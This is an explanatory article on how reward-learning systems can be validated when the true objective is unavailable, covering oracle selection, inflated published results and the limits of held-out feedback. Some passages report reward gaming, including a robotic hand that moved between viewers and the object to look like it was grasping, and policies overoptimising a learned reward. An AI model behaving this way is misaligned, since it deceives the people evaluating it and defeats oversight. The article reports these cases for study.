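# Validating reward learning when the true objective is hidden

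## Why is validation circular when the true objective is hidden?

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their demonstrations, comparisons or ratings. Engineers use it when nobody can write the objective as a formula. Validating the trained system means checking it against evidence it did not learn from, but the obvious evidence, the objective itself, is missing.

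Suppose a team wants a language model that summarises long documents well. It asks people several thousand times which of two summaries of the same document is better. It uses their answers to fit a reward model, a function that takes a document and a summary and returns a number, and then trains the summariser to write text that gets high numbers. The outcome depends on settings that nobody knows how to choose in advance, so the team trains twenty versions. It can release only one, but it doesn't know how good any of them really is.

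### How the twenty versions come about

The usual name for this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three connected processes: people evaluate outputs, a reward model learns to imitate the evaluations, and an optimiser adjusts the AI system until its outputs score well. For pairwise comparisons the reward model commonly rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

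P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for summary A. If the two summaries have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% probability that a person prefers A. If A scores one unit higher, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

The summariser is a policy, a rule that chooses actions or produces answers. Policies are often neural networks. Before training one, the team chooses its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the network) or the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the original model. During training, the team saves successive copies of the network, called checkpoints. Longer training can make a network worse on new material because it starts to fit accidents of its data (overfitting), so the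 team may keep an earlier checkpoint (early stopping). Each finished model or saved checkpoint that the team considers is a candidate.

The standard way to choose between candidates is to split the data in three. Engineers fit the candidates on training data, compare them on validation data, and use the test data once at the end to estimate how the winner will do on data that wasn't used to build or choose it. This works in image recognition, where the validation labels are correct or nearly so. Our team can only hold out more human comparisons. Those comparisons are evidence about the true objective, which is what the people concerned want achieved, whether or not anyone can measure it. But they are not ground truth, which is the set of correct labels or true reward values available to an experimenter running a benchmark but not to a real user.

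*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) shows that starting from a different pretrained model can improve reward-model performance by up to 14% over the most common choice. Plausible selection criteria can also favor different models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that models fine-tuned on human-written examples began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by validation loss (prediction error on held-out examples). Further passes still improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. The researchers chose their final model by reward-model score. Stopping when validation loss was lowest would have given them a model that people rated lower.

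### The circularity

Suppose the team did have a function that returned the true value of any summary. It could use the function to score all twenty candidates and keep the best. But it could also train the summariser directly on that function instead of a reward model, and the money spent on thousands of comparisons would have been wasted. A team can therefore choose this way only if it doesn't need reward learning.

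*Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) explicitly makes this argument about systems that learn by copying an expert. If the true reward were available for validation, it could be used for training instead. The same problem arises in fields that don't involve rewards. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) examines methods that supposedly learn a task from a handful of examples, and finds that researchers had tuned many of them on large validation sets. Researchers with that much labelled data could add it to the training set, and would then no longer be learning from a handful of examples. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) makes the same point about image classifiers meant for unfamiliar conditions. Someone who has labelled images from those conditions "could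 just train on" them.

Oracle selection means choosing candidates with the ground truth that the method is supposed to do without. It is an easy mistake to make because researchers develop their methods on benchmarks where the ground truth is available. *Do We Use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2022) observes that simulated users play a major role in developing and evaluating reward learning for robots because a simulation comes with a ground truth. Using that ground truth to grade a finished method is fine, and hard to avoid. But if researchers also use it to pick the hyperparameters, the grade reflects the oracle's help as well as the method. Audits in several fields have measured how this affects published results.

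Something must replace the oracle as the validator, the procedure that scores candidates so that someone can choose one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a validator is incomplete. They regard choosing hyperparameters as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and one that needs its own assumptions about how the available data relate to the conditions of use. This seems right, and it means that a new reward-learning algorithm would have to come with tuning instructions that someone without the ground truth could follow.

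Validation need not be circular when the true objective can be measured but is too expensive to use throughout training. Training a policy can take millions of reward evaluations, while comparing twenty candidates might take a few hundred. A team could well afford a panel of specialists for a few hundred evaluations but not for millions. Using the panel's judgements to select a candidate is legitimate as long as the eventual user could buy the same judgements. The fair comparison, as Perez and colleagues argue, is then with a method that can train on all the labelled data, including the validation examples.

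### The reward model, the policy and the oversight procedure

The team's question was which summariser to release, but a bad summary can have its origin in any of three places.

Researchers commonly evaluate a reward-learning algorithm by watching a policy it produced. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, point out that when such a policy fails, the observer often cannot tell whether the learned reward was wrong or the optimiser did a poor job of maximising a good one. Success is ambiguous too. In one experiment, they trained a reward model for a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. As far as they could tell, the learned reward was 0 whenever a goal block was visible and 1 whenever none was. In the original world this rewarded nearly the same behaviour, because an agent standing on the block hides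 it. Policies trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as policies trained on the real one, even after the researchers added a second goal. But they note that if the grid contained an object that deletes the goal blocks, an agent pursuing the faulty reward would go straight to it.

A good policy does not guarantee a good reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that some learned rewards could not train a new policy from scratch. Researchers may miss this failure if they look only at the policy trained alongside the reward. Low validation loss does not guarantee a good policy either. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the reward model with the worst validation loss in one group was robust when a policy was optimised hard against it, while others with better validation loss led to overoptimisation,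 in which the learned score keeps rising and true quality falls.

Both depend on the oversight procedure, meaning who gave the feedback, what they could see, how long they had, and what instructions and tools they used. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment where people rated flat renderings of a robotic hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object, which looked like grasping from their angle. They also cite a study in which human evaluators of machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. If our team's annotators miss errors like these, a reward model can predict their choices perfectly and still reward summaries with serious mistakes. Testing on held-out comparisons would not reveal this, because they come from the same people with the same blind spots.

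### What the score is for

According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), reward models are "compared, selected and trusted" by their benchmark accuracy, which is a heavy reliance on one number.

Picking the best of twenty candidates depends only on their order, and mainly on which one comes first. Researchers measure agreement between a validator's order and the true order with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). They measure the damage of a wrong choice as regret, the true value lost by taking the chosen candidate instead of the best one available. A validator can be badly wrong and still have zero regret. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models error-prone judging. In that model, a bias that raises every candidate's score by the same amount, such as annotators being uniformly generous, cannot change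 the winner, but a bias towards particular candidates, such as long summaries, can.

A uniform bias doesn't change which candidate wins, but it does distort an estimate of how good the winner is in absolute terms. Reward-model scores are especially unhelpful for this estimate because their zero point is arbitrary. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of its predictions. The InstructGPT researchers set zero at the average score of their annotators' own written examples. A positive score on that scale means that the reward model rates a response above the average of those examples, which doesn't establish that the response is good.

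The team must also decide whether to deploy any summariser at all. If all twenty drop a crucial warning once in fifty documents, even the top one in a perfect ranking would be unfit for a hospital. Deployment therefore requires an absolute estimate of performance, a justified threshold, and some reason to think the test conditions resemble those of use. On the last point, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) warn in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that watching a trained policy only tells us about the environment in which we watched it, and that the same reward may encourage very different behaviour in a slightly different one.

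### Luck and information

Choosing the highest score tends to produce a high score, for two reasons that are easy to run together.

The best validation score tends to exaggerate a setting's true accuracy, partly because of luck. Suppose the team tries 100 settings, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and measures each with a standard error of 2 points, about what a validation set of 525 comparisons would give. Some settings will score above 70% by chance, and the team will pick the one with the highest score. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) puts the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution at 5.015 standard deviations. By symmetry, the highest is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured accuracy would be about 70 + 2.5 × 2 = 75% on average. With 20 settings, it would be about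 73.7%. These figures assume independent errors. Settings scored on the same items share part of their error, which makes the exaggeration smaller.

Real differences between candidates also shrink the winner's expected overestimate. Arbuzov gives this overestimate as √(V(1 − λ)) × m, where V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality, and m is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. Suppose the true accuracies of the 100 settings also vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that λ is one half. The winner then scores about 77% but has a true accuracy of about 73.5%, so its apparent gain over the average setting is twice its real gain.

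Such exaggeration is easy to find in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by public votes. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), Hu and Tang let language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small, reused set of questions. The final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Rescoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

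The other reason is that users lack the information used to choose the setting. The setting with the highest score really is better, so the score needs no correction, but a user could not have found that setting. The clearest numbers come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who tested image classifiers on Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from one domain (one source of images) to another. They hid each domain in turn and trained on the rest, with twenty random settings per method. One method, invariant risk minimisation, is meant to ignore cues whose meaning shifts in this way. When they chose settings using held-out images from the training domains, as a user would have to, it averaged 51.8% accuracy on the hidden domains, against 52.0% for ordinary training. When they used labelled images from the hidden domain instead, it averaged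 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training.

The 70.2% score is not due to chance. The images used for selection were separate from those used for the final score, and the standard error was 0.2 points. Testing on another ten thousand fresh images from the hidden domains would give about the same score. The usual advice to keep a clean test set protects against lucky results, but it doesn't stop the selection from using information about the hidden domains.

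Information about deployment also enters development in less visible ways. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023), a textbook, treats development as a closed system that should receive no knowledge of the deployment conditions. The leaks it lists are tuning on labelled examples from deployment, inspecting such examples by eye and adjusting a setting, and changing hyperparameters until a public benchmark score goes up. It also acknowledges that the ideal defeats itself, because once researchers measure performance on an unseen domain, that domain is no longer unseen.

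The practical test is to run the selection again with a validator that a user would have, and compare the two winners on the ground truth. The difference between their scores is the oracle gap. On Colored MNIST, the gap was 18.4 points for invariant risk minimisation and 6.5 for ordinary training, so selecting with the oracle made a method that was no better than the baseline appear to beat it by almost 12 points.

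## How much are published results inflated by tuning on the truth?

The gap on Colored MNIST shows how much tuning on hidden labels can distort a comparison, but not whether researchers publish scores obtained this way. The best evidence that they do comes from unsupervised domain adaptation, where a model trained on labelled data of one kind has to work on unlabelled data of another kind. For example, a team might have labelled photographs of animals (the source) and want to classify unlabelled drawings of animals (the target).

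### Papers and their code

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. For the 35 papers with official code, they could compare the selection method described in the text with the one in the code.

| Selection method | Papers naming it | Repositories using it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all target labels | 0 | 30 |
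| Accuracy on some target labels | 3 | 2 |
| Target labels for hyperparameters, consistency of predictions for early stopping | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy on source labels | 0 | 1 |
| Source accuracy plus distance between source and target features | 2 | 0 |
| Entropy (uncertainty) of target predictions | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse validation | 2 | 0 |
| Importance-weighted cross-validation | 2 | 0 |
| Deep embedded validation | 2 | 0 |

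The code in 33 of the 35 repositories relied on target labels in some form. Twenty-four of the papers named no selection method. Eleven named one, but the code matched the named method in only two of them, and both openly declared using a labelled subset of the target.

The last three rows are the most awkward because those methods are meant to avoid the need for target labels. Reverse validation trains a second model from the target back to the source, where labels are available. Importance weighting gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target, and deep embedded validation refines it. Six papers named one of these three methods, but the code for five used the target labels and the code for the sixth used entropy. Researchers sometimes tidy or rewrite code before releasing it, so a mismatch doesn't prove how any one paper got its numbers, but it is hard to explain 33 repositories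 that way.

Domain adaptation and reward learning both assume the ground truth is unavailable, even though their benchmarks contain it. Domain adaptation is also easy to audit, because the selection step is usually a few lines of public code. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for reward learning.

The parallel is weaker in other ways. Realistic selection should be easier in reward learning because a team can usually hold out some human judgements of the task it cares about, even if they are fallible, whereas a domain-adaptation team has correct labels for the source but none for the target. However, a policy changes the situations it meets and trains against the learned reward, including its errors, which should make selection harder than it is for a classifier that has no influence over which images it receives. The size of the inflation in domain adaptation is therefore a poor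 guide to its size in reward learning.

### Re-running the methods

Selecting with the target labels might do little harm to comparisons if every method had the same help. Musgrave and colleagues re-ran methods from 20 papers on 19 transfer tasks, each from one source to one target, and compared them with DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), a standard baseline. DANN trains a network to produce features that a second network cannot use to distinguish source images from target images.

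In papers from 2021, the best method's largest average lead over DANN on any task was 15.7 points on Office31 and 20.3 on OfficeHome, two collections of object images. In the re-run, the largest leads were 5.6 and 7.9 points. The 20.3-point lead was on the task of moving from product images to art, where the best re-run method beat DANN by only 3.5 points (64.2% against 60.7%). Seven of the re-run methods had a lower average on OfficeHome than a model trained only on the source images.

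The re-run also chose its settings with the target labels, so something other than tuning on those labels shrank the lead from 15.7 to 5.6.

Several things could explain the falls. Papers in this field usually report accuracy on the same target images the method trained on. Musgrave and colleagues instead set aside a fifth of the images for testing, and they averaged accuracy over classes instead of over images. Among methods that beat the source-only model, these two changes together lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point on Office31 and 1.4 on OfficeHome. Much of that should cancel when one method's score is subtracted from another's, so it can hardly account for falls of 10.1 and 12.4 points. Setting images aside also left 20% less training data, which may matter more on Office31, where one domain has only 398 training images. The re-run did not measure this effect separately.

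Tuning is probably the largest factor. The re-run searched 100 random settings per task for every method, including DANN. Researchers proposing a new method seldom re-implement the old ones, so a baseline may go years without a serious search. The published lead over DANN on Office31 grew from 2.2 points in 2016 to 15.7 in 2021, which is consistent with a baseline that nobody retuned, but also with real progress. The re-run may also be unfair to some newer methods, because it used one optimiser and one batch size throughout. It covered only some of the published methods.

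Unequal tuning and oracle selection make each other worse. When researchers use true labels as the validator, each extra setting they try can raise their own method's score, while a baseline copied from an old table stays the same. Extra trials help much less when the validator is poor. When Musgrave and colleagues selected with label-free validators instead, accuracy on most tasks fell by more than the differences between methods.

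### Large validation sets in small-data research

Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Researchers usually simulate it by removing most of the training labels from a fully labelled dataset, but they often keep all the validation labels. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) points out that many experiments on SVHN, a set of digit images, trained on 1,000 labels and tuned on about 7,000. *DMT* (2020) describes the same practice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Most earlier work there tuned on 5,000 images, which was more than the number of labelled images used for training.

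Oliver and colleagues gave 1,000 tuning trials to each method and to a baseline that used only the labelled images. One method, the Π-Model, trains a network to give consistent answers for the same image under random noise or small alterations. An earlier paper had reported that it cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the re-run it cut the error from 20.26% to 16.37%, so the gain shrank from 22.5 points to 3.9. About 14.6 points of that 18.6-point difference come from the better baseline, and the other 4.0 come from a worse result for the method itself. The re-run used a different network, so it isn't a strict replication. But another paper had already reported that the same method cut the error from 13.60% to 11.29%, a gain of 2.3 points, so readers would have had trouble knowing which figure to believe.

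This re-run also tuned on the full validation set. To see what a realistic set could do, Oliver and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent yes-or-no results is likely to stray from its true value:

P(|measured error − true error| < p) > 1 − 2 exp(−2np²)

Setting p = 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.95, for 95% confidence of being within one percentage point, gives n ≈ 18,400 validation examples. Differences between methods in this field are often about a point, and the training sets contain a few thousand labels at most. The bound is cautious, and comparing two models on the same examples removes some of the noise, so they also measured the differences between methods directly on ten separate validation sets of each size drawn from SVHN. With 100 validation examples, a tenth the size of the training set, the noise still exceeded the differences.

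They concluded that heavy tuning might be futile with so few labels. In *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023), however, tuning substantially raised validation scores on four medical datasets with realistic validation sets, and test scores rose too. The two findings are compatible because a hundred labels can be enough to rule out a terrible learning rate, even if they are too few to separate two good methods that differ by half a point. Published rankings depend mostly on comparisons between methods that close.

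Neither study measured how much accuracy a method loses when its user has to choose with realistic data. Perez and colleagues measured this for few-shot prompting, in which a language model sees a handful of worked examples and then answers a new question. They tested nine models on 41 kinds of factual question, with about twelve candidate prompts for each kind and five labelled examples. Selecting prompts by cross-validation (testing each example with the others as the worked examples) gave accuracy 5 to 7 points below that of the best prompt. This was only 20 to 40% of the way from the accuracy of an average prompt to that of the best one. For the largest model, GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Increasing the number of examples to as many as 40 did not consistently improve the results.

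### Language models trained by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model answers questions, mostly in mathematics or programming, and earns a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. Several groups are now trying to train models without the correct answers. One approach, described in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025), rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, warn that such signals can reinforce a model's own errors, and they score each response by the probability a separate model assigns it. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a vote selects a candidate answer, and the model earns a positive reward only if a formal proof confirms it. This method matched training on the correct answers in pass@1, the share of questions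 a model gets right in a single attempt.

The correct answers here are like target labels in domain adaptation. They come with the benchmark, so researchers can easily tune on them or stop training at the checkpoint that scores best on them.

So far, re-evaluations have mainly found more basic problems. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that many published gains were within the noise. The 2024 AIME mathematics exam, a popular benchmark, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. On the small benchmarks they tested, the same model's scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across random seeds. They retested published models under one protocol, with ten seeds on the small exams. The developers of three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but the models scored 28.9%, 31.3%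 and 29.7% on the 2024 exam, against 28.7% for the model they started from. Most other models trained from that starting point showed no meaningful gain either. DeepScaleR was the exception, scoring 37.0%.

Reinforcement learning can still improve language models. In the same study, training a 7-billion-parameter base model with a method called Oat-Zero raised its score on MATH500, a larger mathematics test, from 64.3% to 79.4%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also describes the gains from verifiable rewards as substantial, and treats what the training adds to the base model as the open question.

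One pattern does look like tuning on the truth. A method called LIMR raised the same base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 20.7% to 30.7%, but its score on the 2025 exam fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such results as overfitting to the older exam. That is plausible, since developers could repeatedly check their methods against the 2024 answers. But the 2025 exam was also much harder for these models from the start, and two sets of 30 questions are too few to confirm the explanation. Their proposed remedy would still need the oracle. They recommend setting each model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to whatever value works best, and finding that value requires correct answers.

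Weak baselines are also a problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers, three of them about rewards based on a model's own confidence. In most of the seven, the reported score for the starting model was well below the official or standardised figure, and in quite a few cases the trained model was worse than the correctly measured starting model. According to *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, a LessWrong post on the same study, better prompts, answer parsing and sampling settings could reproduce these gains without training.

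Even a real gain may not come from the reward. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues built a toy problem with two actions that are equally good on average. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm for language models, drifted towards whichever action the starting model already preferred, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, behaved as expected. If the starting model's favourite answer is usually right, such drift could raise accuracy under random rewards. *Mirage or Method* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines claims that one training example is enough or that rewards needn't be very accurate, and links the conflicting conclusions to how well the model already suits the task. A team that validated a label-free reward only with models already well suited to their tasks would learn little about the reward.

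### Does oracle selection measure a method's upper limit?

Oracle selection has a respectable defence, which Musgrave and colleagues mention themselves. In research, the oracle can show the best accuracy a method can reach. Selecting with today's validators would mix their faults with the method's own, so researchers might reject a good idea even though a better validator may soon be invented.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept a limited version of this. They allow oracle results for unfinished methods, as a step towards finished ones, if researchers label them as such, restrict access to the test data, and don't compare them with baselines tuned without the oracle. Their own oracle could score only 20 settings per method, each at the end of training, so they note that the results might be too low as well as too high. This is a problem for the defence, because the "limit" depends on how long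 the researchers search.

The larger problem is that readers use these scores to decide which method is better. That works only if oracle selection ranks methods in a similar order to realistic selection, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results show that it may not. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven datasets. When they selected models using held-out data from the training domains, invariant risk minimisation ranked eighth on average accuracy. With oracle selection it ranked second, while ordinary training fell from third to sixth. The rank correlation between the two orderings is only about 0.3.

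Part of this reshuffling must be noise, since the best and worst averages differ by less than two points under either validator. The rise of invariant risk minimisation comes mostly from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, the method would rank last of the nine even with oracle selection, so a reader who saw only the oracle averages would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other six datasets.

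The ranking of methods reversed more clearly in few-shot learning. ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning a language model on 32 labelled examples, had a published average of 77.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, ahead of two older methods, iPET (76.8) and PET (74.1). When Perez and colleagues re-tuned two of ADAPET's settings using only the 32 examples, its average fell to 73.0 with cross-validation and 73.4 with a related criterion. Both scores were below those of the older methods and slightly below the 73.9 expected from choosing the settings at random. The comparison is slightly unfair to ADAPET, because the older methods kept their published scores and it is unclear how their developers chose their designs.

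Methods also differ in how much they need the oracle. In *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, Wang, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) studied systems that learn from video-game images and then label every pixel of a street scene. Earlier researchers had reported results on the official validation images, and some had also used those images to choose their hyperparameters. Wang and colleagues varied two settings of each of six methods over ranges they considered reasonable. The scores measure overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent.

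| Method | Best settings | Worst settings |
|---|---|---|
| IAST | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| CBST | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| FADA | 46.8 | 30.0 |
| IntraDA | 44.0 | 32.4 |
| AdvEnt | 43.7 | 6.9 |
| AdaptSegNet | 42.2 | 10.1 |

CBST and FADA are practically tied at their best, but a user who couldn't tune them would be wrong to treat them as equals. CBST with its worst settings beats IntraDA, AdvEnt and AdaptSegNet with their best. A sensible user would rarely choose the worst settings, so the right-hand column is too pessimistic as a forecast, but it shows how methods perform when badly tuned, which a table of upper limits leaves out. An oracle score can support the claim that a method has promise, but a claim that it will serve users better than another method needs a validator that those users would have.

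### How much of this evidence concerns reward learning?

Very little of this evidence comes from reward learning. The audits of domain adaptation, semi-supervised learning, few-shot learning and domain generalisation all concern models that predict labels or answers, and none examined a reward model trained on human feedback. The language-model studies do involve rewards, but those rewards come from answer checks or models' own outputs instead of people's judgements, and the inflation these studies document comes mostly from noise and weak baselines. The closest evidence is from imitation learning, where Hussenot and colleagues found that tuning on the true reward overstates what a user without access to that reward could achieve.

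The audits establish that researchers fall into oracle selection even in a field whose name rules it out, and that readers often can't detect it from the papers. Reward-learning researchers work with similar benchmarks and incentives, so it would be surprising if they avoided it. The number of points it adds to their results is unknown.

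## What can held-out feedback say about a learned reward?

A team that can't select using the ground truth usually relies on feedback it kept out of training. Our team with the twenty summarisers could set aside 1,000 of its comparisons, fit the reward model on the rest, and check how well the model predicts those 1,000 choices.

### The default check

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the summary that the person chose. The other common score is the loss, which for one pair is

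log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the person's actual choice. A reward model that scores every summary equally has a loss of 0.69. If the chosen summary scores 2.2 points higher than the other, the formula gives it a 90% chance of being chosen and the loss is 0.11. If it scores 2.2 points lower, the loss is 2.3.

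The loss depends on the size of the scores, while accuracy depends only on their order within each pair. If the team multiplies every score by ten, accuracy stays the same, but a chosen summary that trailed by 2.2 points now trails by 22, and the loss for that pair rises to 22. The size of the scores also affects training, because it determines how much the reward counts relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model. A team that looks only at accuracy can miss an overconfident reward model.

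The highest possible accuracy depends on how consistent people are. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), ten people familiar with a racing game compared the driving of AI agents. They agreed with one another on 78.5% of pairs, and a vision-language model (which takes video as well as text) agreed with them on 74.1%. A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, although the researchers regard 78.5% as the upper bound. For example, if each person departs from the majority view on 12.2% of pairs, independently of the others, then two people agree on 0.878² + 0.122² = 78.6% of pairs, while a model that always predicts the majority view agrees with each person on 87.8%.

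Held-out accuracy measures how well the reward model predicts the judgements of the same people who gave the training feedback, including their blind spots, on the same kind of behaviour. But training a policy changes the behaviour, often a great deal.

### Two reward models that both score 90%

Suppose one in 1,000 of the summaries in the team's data contains an invented quotation, which makes it worthless. The team fits two reward models, A and B. Model A scores these summaries 3 points below ordinary ones. Model B scores them 3 points above, perhaps because people liked the real quotations in its training data. The 1,000 held-out pairs contain about two such summaries. Model B gets both of those pairs wrong but gets two more of the other pairs right than model A does, so each model correctly predicts 900 of the 1,000 choices.

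The team now trains one policy on each reward model. Suppose training maximises the average score minus β times the divergence from the original model, where β is the strength of the penalty. The ideal policy then has a simple form:

new probability of a summary ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

If all ordinary summaries score 0, model B gives 2% of summaries with invented quotations when β is 1, 29% when β is 0.5, and 96% when β is 0.3. Under model A, the share is below 0.01% at all three settings. The team could have noticed the problem from only two pairs, well below the random error of about nine pairs in the count of correct answers.

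A short calculation shows when low error does protect the user. Let r be the true reward of an output and r̂ the learned one, both between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average gap between them over the data. Suppose that neither the best policy for r nor the best policy for r̂ produces any output more than K times as often as it occurs in the data. Replacing r with r̂ then changes the average value of each policy by at most Kε. The second policy is at least as good as the first when r̂ does the scoring, so

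regret ≤ 2Kε

With K = 5 and ε = 0.01, the user loses at most a tenth of the scale. But if a policy always produces one output that makes up a ten-thousandth of the data, K is 10,000. The learned reward could give that output the top score when it is worthless and be exactly right about everything else. Its average error would then be only 0.0001, but the policy that maximizes it would always produce the worthless output.

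For any fixed training or held-out error above zero, some data distribution allows almost the largest possible regret. Low regret is guaranteed if the error is small compared with the probability of the rarest possible output, but there are so many possible summaries that the rarest have a probability of practically zero. Reweighting the held-out comparisons towards the new policy's outputs can help, but only where the data contain such outputs.

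Many rare errors do no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact training steps. They prove that errors on a set of outputs change the trained policy by at most δ if the starting policy's probability of producing anything in the set is no more than

2δ / (Δ × exp(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest error, B is the size of the features that describe the outputs, and T is the training time. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially as T grows. The model will seldom reach the invented quotations after brief training, but it may after long training with a weak penalty.

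Some reward errors even help training. In one of their simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a more common mediocre output has 0.8, and all others have −1. A policy trained on the true rewards first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre output −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. Held-out accuracy does not distinguish this helpful error from one that ruins the policy.

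### Many rewards fit the same feedback

Collecting more comparisons reduces random error, but it can leave several rewards tied. Theorists call this non-identifiability.

Some ties are harmless. Gleave and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if one can turn into the other like this:

R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The constant λ is any positive number, γ is the discount factor (slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less), and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. A designer might use Φ to add reward for every step a robot takes towards a door and subtract it for every step away. Along any path the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving only a constant that depends on the starting state. The two rewards therefore have the same best policies in every environment, so nobody needs to work out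 which one is the true reward. Adding Φ in this way is known as potential shaping.

Other ties are dangerous. In an example from the same paper, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there under either reward. If something blocks A after deployment, an agent following the learned reward goes to C, the worst of the three. Demonstrations that all end in A fit both rewards equally well, no matter how many there are. Comparisons between B and C would distinguish the two rewards, if the dataset includes any.

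When people make systematic mistakes, their comparisons don't show which preferences are mistaken. Suppose people's choices depend on a summary's real quality plus a bonus for confident wording. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model would learn the sum of the two and reach the highest possible held-out accuracy. The data would look the same whether people want confident wording or are fooled by it. More feedback from the same people would only make the team surer of the sum. To separate quality from the bonus, the team needs another kind of evidence, such as checks of the summaries against their source documents.

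### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward

In many systems the policy and the reward model learn together. The policy acts, people compare clips of what it did, the reward model updates, and the policy trains again. The final policy has therefore learned from a series of reward models. A relearning test freezes the last reward model and uses it to train a new policy from scratch.

McKinney and colleagues ran this test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends on its speed and effort. They generated 2,000 comparisons from the true reward with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the feedback had random errors but no systematic ones. They varied how long they trained the original policy, up to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh policies on each reward. Training the original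 policy for longer improved it but made the fresh policies worse.

Their explanation is that the well-trained policy filled the dataset with clips of good running. The reward model was therefore trained on few examples of the step from bad running to good, which matters most for an untrained policy. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the data they show. If it is right, held-out comparisons would not reveal the problem, because they would also consist mostly of good running.

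A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely left that room, so the data barely constrained the reward outside it. As a result, the reward model scored some outside squares too high. Some fresh policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every fresh policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about equally with one reward model or five.

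Rewards learned from demonstrations can fail in the same way. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together until the policy's behaviour resembles an expert's. In a simulated maze, the policies trained alongside the rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). New policies trained on the same two rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

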